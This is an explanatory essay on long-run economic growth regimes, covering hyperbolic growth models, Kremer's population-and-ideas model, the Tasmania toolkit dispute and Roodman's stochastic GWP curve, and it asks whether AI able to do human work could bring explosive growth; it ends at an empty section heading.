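# Long-run growth regimes: past changes, and whether advanced AI could bring another

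## Growth rates, growth regimes and the question about AI

Economists of long-run growth study how much people have produced over centuries and millennia, and why the pace has changed. Their broadest measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. By the usual estimates, GWP has risen for most of the last 10,000 years and has tended to grow faster as it grew larger. In the richest countries, growth stopped accelerating more than a century ago, and output per person has since risen at much the same average rate, through electrification, two world wars and the arrival of the computer. Some economists and forecasters now think that AI able to do most human work could restart the acceleration. Others expect AI to keep the steady rate going a while longer, as earlier technologies did.

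### Output, output per person and doubling times

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The early number is just 4 million people multiplied by $400 per person a year, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

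An economy can grow because it has more people or because each person produces more. The growth rate of total output is close to the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person. For most of history, nearly all growth came from extra people. Maddison's estimates of world output per person, which Roodman adopts, are $467 for the year 1, $453 for 1000 and $566 for 1500, a gain of about a fifth in fifteen centuries. In modern rich countries, a larger share of growth comes from output per person. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the study.

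These small percentages are easier to picture as doubling times. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives roughly the number of years a quantity takes to double, which is about 70 at 1% and 23 at 3%. Growth from $1.6 billion to $74 trillion amounts to about fifteen and a half doublings. If they had been spread evenly over 12,000 years, each would have taken almost 800 years, but the latest took 19, from 2000 to 2019.

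### The growth equation

One short equation covers most of the patterns in dispute. Let Y be the size of the economy and t the time in years:

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount of output the economy adds per year. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, s·Y^B. The constant s sets the overall pace, and the exponent B determines how the growth rate changes with output.

If B = 0, Y^B equals 1 whatever the size of the economy, so the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech the word means "very fast". An economy that grows by a steady 0.1% a year is growing exponentially. If B is above 0, the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is super-exponential growth.

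With s = 0.01 and B = 1, an economy grows by 1% a year at size 1, 2% at size 2 and 4% at size 4. The first doubling takes 50 years, compared with about 69 at a constant 1%, because growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. The second doubling takes 25 years and the third 12.5. The sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … stays below 100 however many terms are added, so the curve passes every finite size before year 100. The table compares this with a constant rate and with an intermediate case.

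| Size of the economy | Year reached if B = 0 | Year reached if B = 0.5 | Year reached if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 69 | 59 | 50 |
| 4 | 139 | 100 | 75 |
| 8 | 208 | 129 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 277 | 150 | 93.75 |
| 32 | 347 | 165 | 96.9 |
| Infinite | never | 200 | 100 |

With B = 1, growth first exceeds 30% a year just over three years before the end. Someone living in the first half of that century would see growth rise slowly from 1% to 2% and might reasonably call it steady.

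The solution Roodman gives in the technical paper implies that the time left until the curve reaches infinity is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. At 1% growth and B = 1, that is 100 years, and halving B doubles the time. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts fitted a curve of this kind to a set of historical GWP estimates and got about 200 years from the same 1% growth, which matches a B of about 0.5.

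The date at which such a curve reaches infinity is its singularity. The word often has mystical connotations outside mathematics, but here it refers only to a property of a curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Researchers who use these models expect the curve to stop fitting before the singularity, and the dispute is over how far growth will get before the fit fails.

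In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to 2,000 years of world population figures. Evidently tongue in cheek, they dated the singularity, when population would become infinite, to Friday 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and population growth had stopped following the curve long before. Roodman notes that it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time he wrote.

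### Two meanings of "hyperbolic"

Growth with B above 0 is usually called "hyperbolic". The word has caused some confusion because writers also use it in a narrower sense, for B = 1, where the growth rate is proportional to size, so that doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, claimed that population grew this way over most of history. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the corresponding claim about the whole economy and found little support for it.

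Roodman objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that B = 1 was the wrong target. He estimates a B of about 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, which means that doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by just under 1.5. Such growth still accelerates and still leads to a singularity, so evidence against B = 1 may not be evidence against a B above 0. Roodman is right that whether B is above 0 matters more for the future than whether it equals 1. In the worked example, lowering B from 1 to 0.5 postpones the singularity by a century, whereas lowering it to 0 removes the singularity. Hyperbolic growth in the wider, more useful sense is therefore growth at a rate proportional to size raised to any positive power B, and B = 1 is the simplest case.

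Growth can accelerate without being hyperbolic. Ord works through an equation in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size, which increases more slowly than any positive power of size. The resulting curve eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date. Rising growth rates alone are therefore not enough to conclude that growth is heading for a singularity.

A growth regime is a period in which the relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate stays the same. In the equation, this means that s and B stay constant. The growth rate itself can change within a regime. Under hyperbolic growth, for example, an economy can go from growing 0.03% a year to 3% a year without a change of regime, because acceleration is part of the regime. If growth speeds up for millennia and then settles at a constant rate, the regime has changed, even if growth never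 slumped. A jump from one constant rate to a higher one is also a change of regime. Garfinkel's preferred alternative for the period around the Industrial Revolution is a single transition of this kind, with no long acceleration leading up to it.

### Two trends that point to different futures

The long record of GWP and the shorter record of the richest economies suggest very different prospects for growth this century. Davidson (2021) compares them in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, another study for Open Philanthropy. In Roodman's data series, GWP growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only about 500 to rise tenfold again.

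| GWP growth per year | When GWP growth first passed it | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | about 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | soon after 1900 | about 23 years |
| 30% | not so far | under 3 years |

Davidson calls growth above 30% a year explosive, and the term has remained in use. Growth did not reach 30% within decades of the 3% mark, as the sequence in the table would suggest. If the interval had shrunk once more in the same proportion, growth would have reached 30% before 1950. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's figures from October 2026: the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the Fund expected 3.1% for 2026. Both rates are close to GWP growth soon after 1900.

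The other trend is frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the country or countries where technology is most advanced and output per person is highest. The United States usually stands in for the frontier. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. On a graph that gives equal height to every doubling, exponential growth makes a straight line, and US output per person since 1870 comes close to one, with a dip for the Great Depression and a rebound around the Second World War. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of Jones's essay by the managing editor of the journal that published it, quotes his list of innovations from this period: electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Apparently none of them changed the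 long-run rate. Davidson points out that growth was less constant in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

Part of the conflict between these trends arises because they describe different quantities. GWP growth includes population growth and catch-up growth, the rapid expansion of poorer countries as they adopt existing technology. Frontier growth includes neither. Historical estimates show that output per person in the United States, England and France also accelerated over the longer run, so the acceleration in total output did not come from population growth alone. The straight-line trend at the frontier is therefore specific to the last century and a half, rather than a result of measuring output per person.

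The conflict is real for forecasts. Starting from growth at the frontier, adding a little for catch-up and expecting population growth to slow gives the conventional outlook, which Roodman sums up as world growth settling at 2.5% a year or less. An expert survey that Davidson cites gave a similar result. The mean forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every respondent was at least 90% sure that the average would stay below 5%. The organisers had shown the respondents growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and nothing earlier, so we can infer little from the answers about what the same people would make of the longer series. The gap between the outlooks is enormous. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would take from 2026 to 2100 to grow about sixfold, whereas at 30% a year it would take seven years.

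### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting AI to bring another change of regime rests on an explanation of why the two trends differ. Davidson gives it in detail, and most of its parts come from earlier growth economists. It has four premises.

1. **Past growth accelerated through idea feedback.** Better ideas about farming, tools and trade raised output. Higher output supported more people, and more people came up with more ideas. Each trip round the loop left a larger population to begin the next.
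2. **The demographic transition stopped the acceleration.** As countries grew richer, death rates fell and then birth rates fell too. Extra output went into higher incomes and no longer into larger families, so the loop lost the link from output back to people.
3. **AI could supply the missing input.** Economists call an input accumulable if its stock rises when output rises. Machines are accumulable, since a richer society can build more of them, and population once was. AI that could do human work, research included, would make labour accumulable again: more output would pay for more AI systems, and these would produce more ideas.
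4. **Nothing else would then hold growth back.** No remaining scarcity, whether of energy, materials, time for experiments, tasks that only people can do or permission to build, would be tight enough to keep growth near its present rate.

Together the premises imply that growth would again rise with the size of the economy, as it did before 1900, but not how fast it would rise. Growth above 30% a year is a further claim, which depends on the strength of the feedback and on how high growth climbs before some limit stops it. An economy could return to a B slightly above 0 and still need centuries to reach that rate.

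The premises also do not all depend on one another. The first two are historical claims that a feedback of this type has driven growth before and that the loss of one particular input stopped it. If Garfinkel is right that the rise in growth was a one-off transition, there is no such precedent. The last two premises could still hold because, as Davidson observes, growth also accelerates in many models that economists built to describe steady modern growth once machines can replace workers. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he has doubts about the fourth premise. He expects the tasks that AI still cannot do, which he calls weak links, to delay the large gains until AI can do nearly all of them.

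## How population and technology accelerated each other

Idea feedback, the mechanism in the first premise, joins two older claims. Thomas Malthus held that the food supply limits population, so better farming increases the population but leaves people about as poor as before. The economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon argued that a larger population has more potential inventors. Kremer combined the two claims in a simple model and tested it against population estimates going back a million years.

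### Kremer's model step by step

The model starts with production:

Y = A·p^α

Y is output, p is population and A is technology. Technology here means everything that lets people get more from the same inputs, including tools, institutions and customs. Because the amount of land is fixed, the exponent on population, α, is below 1, and each extra person adds less output than the last. With α = 2/3, doubling the population without any change in technology raises output by 59% and lowers output per person by 21%.

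Output per person is Y/p, or A·p^(α−1). The second assumption is Malthusian: population grows when income is above a certain level, which we can call ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. This "subsistence" level can be higher than the bare minimum for survival. If population adjusts at once, income always equals ȳ, and solving for population gives

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 2/3, the exponent is 3, so doubling A lets the land support eight times as many people at the same income. The growth rate of population is 1/(1−α) times that of technology.

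The third assumption is that technology improves in proportion to the number of people:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

Here g is research productivity per person. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and an invention raises A by a given percentage. Substituting this into the relation between the two growth rates gives the main result:

(dp/dt)/p = g·p/(1−α)

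The growth rate of population is proportional to population. This is the growth equation with B = 1 and people in place of output. Since income per person stays at ȳ, GWP grows at the same rate as population, so its growth rate is also proportional to its level.

Suppose 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year. With α = 2/3, population grows by 0.06% a year. Once there are 200 million people, technology improves by 0.04% a year and population grows by 0.12%. This acceleration requires both links. If technology improves at a constant rate, population also grows at a constant rate, and if the number of inventors stays the same, technology improves at a constant rate.

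In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond. Faster population growth then requires higher income, so income rises slowly as population growth accelerates, until people are rich enough that population growth falls.

### Why ideas have to be shared

Economists call a good nonrival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A plough is rival because two farmers cannot use it in different fields at the same time, but its design is nonrival. Inventing the design takes the same amount of work whether ten people or ten million use it.

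The acceleration depends on people being able to use each other's inventions. If each invention improved only the inventor's own work, doubling the population would double the number of inventions, but also the number of people who each needed one. Technology would improve no faster on average than before, and the population growth rate would stay constant.

Sharing also explains why large countries need not be more technologically advanced than small ones. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use technologies invented by at least as many people. The relevant population is everyone among whom ideas spread, even slowly. For most of history, that was nearly the whole world, except for societies with no outside contact.

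China and India had huge populations but for a long time produced little research, which seems to conflict with the idea that more people means more invention. Crowding may make people too poor to invent much. Kremer allows for this by letting research productivity rise with income. If land's share of output is a third, adding people without improving technology reduces total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Even then, growth still accelerates in the long run. In the model, population grows because technology has already improved, so income per person does not fall and people remain as inventive as they were.

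### If ideas get harder to find

The simple model assumes that an invention raises technology by the same percentage however advanced technology already is. Kremer also considers a more general research equation, proposed by Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour, and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ measures returns to more researchers. It is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work and above 1 if they gain from specialising and talking to each other. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The simple model is the case where everyone counts as research labour, λ = 1 and β = 0.

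Dividing by A gives a growth rate of technology of δ·p^λ·A^(−β). Under Malthusian conditions A is proportional to p^(1−α), so population growth varies with

p^(λ − β(1−α))

The exponent here is B. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β(1−α), which can happen even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Better technology makes the next idea harder to find, but it also feeds more people who can look for it. With α = 2/3, doubling technology supports eight times as many people.

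For example, if λ = 1 and β = 1, each invention adds a constant absolute amount to technology, and B is still 2/3. Kremer also looked for values that fit both the historical acceleration and modern conditions, in which technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%, and found λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6.

β could be much higher. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1, which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived from modern US data. With λ = 1 and a land share of a third, B is then −0.03, and the acceleration disappears. Garfinkel similarly concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the model may no longer imply hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is based on more recent data. The result also depends on land's share. If capital such as buildings and tools grows along with output, land is the only fixed input, and its share might be as low as a tenth. B is then 0.69 even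 with β = 3.1. I doubt that an estimate from modern American research describes Neolithic farmers, so I would not treat either result as decisive. But they show that idea feedback can exist without being strong enough to accelerate growth.

The same historical pattern could arise without any effect of population on invention. With λ = 0 and β = −3, each idea would make the next so much easier that technology would accelerate by itself. Doubling technology would then raise its growth rate eightfold. Kremer rules this out because technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

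### Crowding as a spur to innovation

Another tradition links population to technology through need. In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth*, Boserup (1965) reversed Malthus's argument by treating population growth as the cause of better farming. Boserup concluded that traditional farming communities are unlikely to change their methods until population growth puts them under pressure. More intensive farming often takes more work for each unit of food, so people with plenty of land have little reason to adopt it. In an account of the book, the Agricultural Policy Analysis Center notes that it gives many examples of techniques people knew about long before they needed them.

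Modern evidence fits at least part of this. *Provisioning an Early City*, a study of farming around Angkor in Cambodia, reviews research on small farms in sub-Saharan Africa. As population density rises, farmers there use more fertiliser, but their farms get smaller and income per farm falls.

Ronald Lee combined Boserup's view with Malthus's in 1988. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* describes the result as the first dynamic model to include both feedbacks. In Lee's equations, growth rates depend on the logarithms of population and technology. Roodman points out that growth can then keep accelerating without reaching a singularity, as in the logarithmic case that Ord works through. Kremer's version uses powers instead of logarithms and does produce a singularity. Whether the curve has a singularity therefore depends on the choice of formula, which the basic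 account of people and ideas does not determine.

Kremer objects to the crowding view because income and the pace of technological change rose together over most of history. If hardship were the main reason people innovate, they should have put less effort into it as their incomes rose. This is a good argument about invention, but it is weaker against Boserup's point about adoption. People might invent at a rate that depends on their numbers but leave many inventions unused until land runs short. Garfinkel, after what he describes as shallow reading on the history of agriculture, also thinks Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

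In Lee's model, extra population growth lowers income at first, perhaps for several centuries, before the technology it induces raises income again. The benefit would be very hard to detect even in population swings lasting 500 years. A useful test of these ideas needs either a much longer record or societies that had no contact with each other for thousands of years, and Kremer tried both.

### The regression on world population

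The first test uses 37 intervals between estimates of world population, from one million BCE to 1990. Kremer regressed the growth rate in each interval on population at its start. The coefficient is 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, so each additional billion people is associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher. If technology improved independently of population, the coefficient would be zero. The intercept is close to zero, as the model requires, and the regression accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. With three other sets of population estimates, the coefficient ranges from 0.50 to 0.82.

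Kremer also estimated the exponent B instead of assuming it was 1. The estimates range from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the years included and whether longer intervals get more weight. Kremer advises treating them with caution.

The next table compares growth in some of these intervals with 0.524 times the population.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Growth per year in the data | Growth implied by the coefficient |
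|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.139% | 0.026% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% | 0.089% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The regression fits the last five centuries well but the first few millennia of farming poorly. Growth after 5000 BCE was about 13 times as fast as the coefficient implies. Such errors hardly affect the regression because they are measured in percentage points, and an error of 0.03 points is tiny compared with the swings in growth during the twentieth century. So most of the 92% of variation that the regression explains comes from the recent end of the record. Growth was also more than twice as fast after 1000 BCE as after the year 1, even though the population was over three times larger by then.

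Garfinkel objected that such a regression shows only that the growth rate has risen, which nobody disputes. A world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards would also produce a B above zero. Roodman replied that a model has to be judged by the pattern of its errors as well as by how closely it fits the data. If the curve has the wrong shape, it will run too high for several periods and then too low for several more. Kremer had looked for such patterns, and Garfinkel's counterexample did not address those checks.

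The results of the checks were mixed, however. Kremer could narrowly reject, at the 1% level, the possibility that the errors wander without tending to return to zero. But the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is close to 2 when successive errors are unrelated, was only 1.10. Kremer suggests that a break around 200 BCE may be responsible. A test for a break in 1800 found none in the full data but found one when the data ended in 1960. Roodman separately criticizes the method for adding an error to each interval without following how a shock, such as a plague, changes all later growth.

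Roodman is right that Kremer did more than show that growth rose, but I don't think Kremer's checks rule out a single step up in growth at the Industrial Revolution. The two accounts differ most clearly before then, when only Kremer's model implies acceleration. Kremer reports that population grew by an average of less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. When longer intervals are given more weight, population significantly predicts growth at every date after 4000 BCE.

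Garfinkel reran the analysis with data starting in 10,000 BCE and added later observations one at a time. B was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. Giving longer intervals more weight made B positive for most of the period, but mainly because of one interval, 10,000 to 5000 BCE. So the pre-industrial evidence for acceleration may come largely from the arrival of farming, which could have been a separate step up in growth. The rise after the year 1 in Kremer's averages also depends on very uncertain population figures.

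### Societies that the rising seas separated

The second test compares several inhabited regions, so it avoids the problem of fitting a curve to a single history. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between these regions and almost ended contact between them. Kremer assumes that they all started with similar technology and the same population density. Larger regions would then have had more people, more inventions and eventually a higher density. The last column of the table shows what the model implies when its constant is set to match the Old World.

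| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia lived by hunting and gathering. The Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Flinders Island is a fifth and much smaller case, which Kremer puts at about 680 square kilometres. Its last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four surviving societies falling into this order would be 1 in 24, or 1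 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

These odds overstate the evidence. They assume that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect, but a larger landmass also has a wider range of climates and more wild plants and animals that people might domesticate. Five cases are far too few to separate these advantages from the number of inventors, and the ranking is equally consistent with any cause that increases with land area.

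The model also fits the regions' population densities less well than their ranking. The density of the Americas was more than six times what the model implies. The constant needed to match the Old World is equivalent to 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, more than six times the 0.524 in the regression. Kremer attributes the discrepancies to possible errors in the starting population, differences in land quality and the simplicity of the research equation. Australia and Tasmania fit better, but only because the model implies that density would hardly change in either place.

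Kremer also gives the example of Britain, which fell behind the Continent after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming about 1,500 years later and metalworking around 2300 BCE. This is good evidence that contact with other societies matters, but we can't learn much from it about the effect of population size.

### The dispute over Tasmania, and other toolkits

Anthropologists and archaeologists have since studied the link between population size and technology much more closely. Their debate has centred on Tasmania, where people once made bone tools and later stopped. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained the loss with a model in which people try to copy the most skilled person they know and usually do a little worse. In a large group, someone occasionally does better, which makes up for the errors. Below a critical size, this happens too rarely and the skill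 declines. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports an objection from Alexander Bentley and Michael O'Brien, who suspect that the result depends on strong assumptions about how skill varies and whom people copy.

Other critics dispute the facts. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects the demographic explanation altogether. Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), reports that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the models and that there are no archaeological data from which to infer that population size directly affects innovation. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay and colleagues, 2019) cites a review reporting that the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but went on to make more complex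 things, including clothes and canoes.

Fay and colleagues also ran an experiment in which successive generations of participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Later generations' planes flew further only when each participant saw one predecessor's work. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memory. The result suggests that more examples don't always help, but we can infer little from it about a population of millions with centuries to sort good designs from bad ones.

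Comparisons of real societies have produced conflicting results. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd) found that islands with small populations had less complicated tools for fishing and gathering seafood. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) examined Tasmania, Arctic hunter-gatherers and Oceania and reached the opposite conclusion. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Collard is also one of the critics in the Tasmanian dispute.

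How people get their food may explain part of the conflict. According to *Tool use as adaptation*, population size is the better predictor of food producers' toolkits, whereas hunter-gatherers have richer toolkits where the risk of running out of food is higher. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later count by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of all tests failed to support the population-size hypothesis.

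This division between hunter-gatherers and farmers weakens Kremer's comparison of separated societies. Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island were all home to hunter-gatherers, which leaves only the Old World and the Americas as examples of farming societies, where population size seems to matter. The division weakens the wider argument less, because farming societies account for most of the population growth since 10,000 BCE.

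Toolkits are also an imperfect test of Kremer's model, because they show how much technology a society has, while his equation concerns how fast people add to it. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* describes several ways the two can differ. A large population may have more inventors, but it may also just lose fewer tools, and contact between groups can bring in ideas from outside. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, and that how people are connected may matter more than how many there are. If the rate of innovation also followed the logarithm of population, growth would have accelerated along a curve like Lee's.

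## One accelerating curve or a few separate growth modes

There are two main ways to describe the GWP record. In the first, a single equation has held since at least the start of farming, with growth speeding up as the economy gets larger and chance explaining the deviations. In the second, the economy has passed through a few growth modes, which are long periods of exponential growth, each at its own characteristic rate, with fairly quick transitions between them. Kremer's regression couldn't distinguish between the two, because a single late step up in growth would also have produced a B above zero.

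The two views lead to different forecasts. A single curve with B above 0 reaches a singularity if it continues, at a date set by its parameters. With separate modes, growth could stay at the industrial rate indefinitely or jump to a faster mode, and the model gives no date for a jump. The only guide is any regularity in the few past jumps.

### Two dates that have passed

When Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot put infinite population on 13 November 2026, they had an argument as well as a curve. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, recount it. Organisms that compete for limited food multiply more slowly as their numbers rise. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might face fewer natural dangers and grow faster. The resulting curve is

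population = C/(t₀ − t)

where C is a constant and t₀ is the date of the singularity. Each time the remaining years halve, population doubles. The fitted exponent was equivalent to a B of 1.01. How the three got their date is unclear, and Roodman suspects that they settled on it informally and fitted the rest of the curve around it.

Starting from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, the curve gives 12 billion in 2010 and 29 billion in 2020. When the date arrived, about 8 billion people were alive. Korotayev and Malkov note that population had begun to diverge from the curve within a few years of the paper's publication.

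Korotayev and Malkov also fitted curves to Maddison's estimates of population and world GDP (GWP) for the years 1 to 1973. They tried the simple curve above and one that squares the time remaining, which corresponds to a B of 0.5.

| Quantity | Curve | Variation explained | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | Simple (B = 1) | 99.56% | 1987 |
| World GDP | Squared (B = 0.5) | 99.86% | 2005 |
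| World population | Simple (B = 1) | 99.91% | 2014 |
| World population | Squared (B = 0.5) | 99.63% | 2065 |

The curve that best fits GDP reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. Its value for 2000 is about $560 trillion, roughly 15 times the actual size of the world economy. All four curves explain more than 99.5% of the variation, but changing the formula moves the date when the curve reaches infinity by 18 years for GDP and 51 years for population.

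As with Kremer's regression, such high percentages come almost entirely from recent data. The best GDP curve puts output in the year 1 at $4.3 billion. Maddison's figure of $467 a person, multiplied by the 170 million people in Kremer's series, gives about $79 billion. The curve is too low by a factor of 18, but the $75 billion error barely affects the percentage because it is so small relative to the $16 trillion economy of 1973.

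### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Roodman wanted a curve that allowed for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and borrowed the mathematics from models of share prices. In slightly simplified notation, the equation is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) − m·Y)·dt + σ·Y^(1+B/2)·dW

The term with s is the growth equation from before. The term with m is a steady loss, as tools wear out and people forget skills. The last term adds a random shock at every instant, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock also affects all later growth.

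The equation is easier to follow if we track X = Y^(−B) instead of Y. X falls as the economy grows, and infinite output corresponds to X = 0. Without losses or shocks, X falls in a straight line, by s·B a year, so it reaches zero at a definite date. Shocks make X fluctuate as it falls.

Roodman fitted this equation to 36 estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, giving the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest. B was estimated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from the economy of 2019, half the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047. Roodman's 95% range of 16 years either side covers error in estimating that median, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. The model's 1 in 10^69 chance that no singularity ever occurs also assumes the equation is right.

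In the simulations that start from the economy of 10,000 BCE, the median date of the singularity is 1527, but some paths take off before 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. If the equation were exactly right, the date of the Industrial Revolution would have depended largely on chance.

The forecast also moves with the data.

| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
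| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |

The last two rows count most against a single accelerating curve, because adding 19 years of data moved the projected singularity 16 years later. AI Impacts found similar instability over a longer span. Curves based on growth between about 500 and 1000 CE reach infinity around 2100, while those based on 1300 to 1950 do so late in the twentieth century.

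Roodman also tested whether chance variation along a single curve could explain the economic revolutions. He fitted the model only to the data before a given date, then checked where the next observation fell among the simulated outcomes. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, any given three consecutive observations would all land that high about once in a thousand times. All four observations since 1990 fell on the low side. The test reveals little about earlier history, because fits to the few observations before about 1500 often failed.

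Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record would suggest. Results for other series support this conclusion. For population, the median singularity date moves to 2175. The model fits output per person badly. Its typical simulated path takes off before 6600 BCE, because a smooth curve can't easily produce thousands of years of nearly flat incomes followed by a steep rise.

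The curve has a basis in theory. Roodman describes an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, investment adds one unit to every stock. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so each stock grows from 2 units to 6. Tripling everything multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth speeds up because higher output increases investment in every input, including technology. This is a good reason to expect acceleration under those conditions, but it doesn't show that they held evenly for 12,000 years.

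### What infinity means in a fitted curve

Extending the preferred curve gives a world economy of $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its size in 2019. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later.

Following the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, Roodman interprets a singularity as the point where something the model leaves out starts to matter. One candidate is the time it takes to adopt inventions, since the equation treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread everywhere at once. A simulation with steps of finite length never reaches infinity, although it can still reach enormous numbers. The model also fixes the share of output that people invest, however drastically their circumstances change, and sets no limit on energy or natural resources.

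Correcting that last omission can reverse the outcome. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year and that production depletes. The slow renewal brings the takeoff forward by about 1,000 years. Then the growing economy uses up resources faster than they recover, the stock collapses, and output falls to zero with it. The simulation keeps the rates of investment and depletion fixed, so it isn't evidence that collapse is likely. But it shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without output ever becoming infinite.

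An infinite value therefore means that the relation between size and growth can't last beyond a certain date, but we can't infer from it what will replace that relation. Roodman interprets this as a sign of instability, with explosion and collapse both possible. Neither happened in the case of the 1960 population curve, as birth rates fell and growth slowed instead.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also argues for taking the curve seriously because giving it even slight weight in a conventional forecast makes the expected size of the future economy infinite. This argument is too strong, since the expected size is infinite only because the model includes infinite outcomes, which Roodman doesn't believe in. A weaker version is still sound. Someone who gives the curve a 5% chance of being roughly right should also give very fast growth a chance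 of a few percent, which is far more than most conventional forecasts allow.

### Hanson's growth modes

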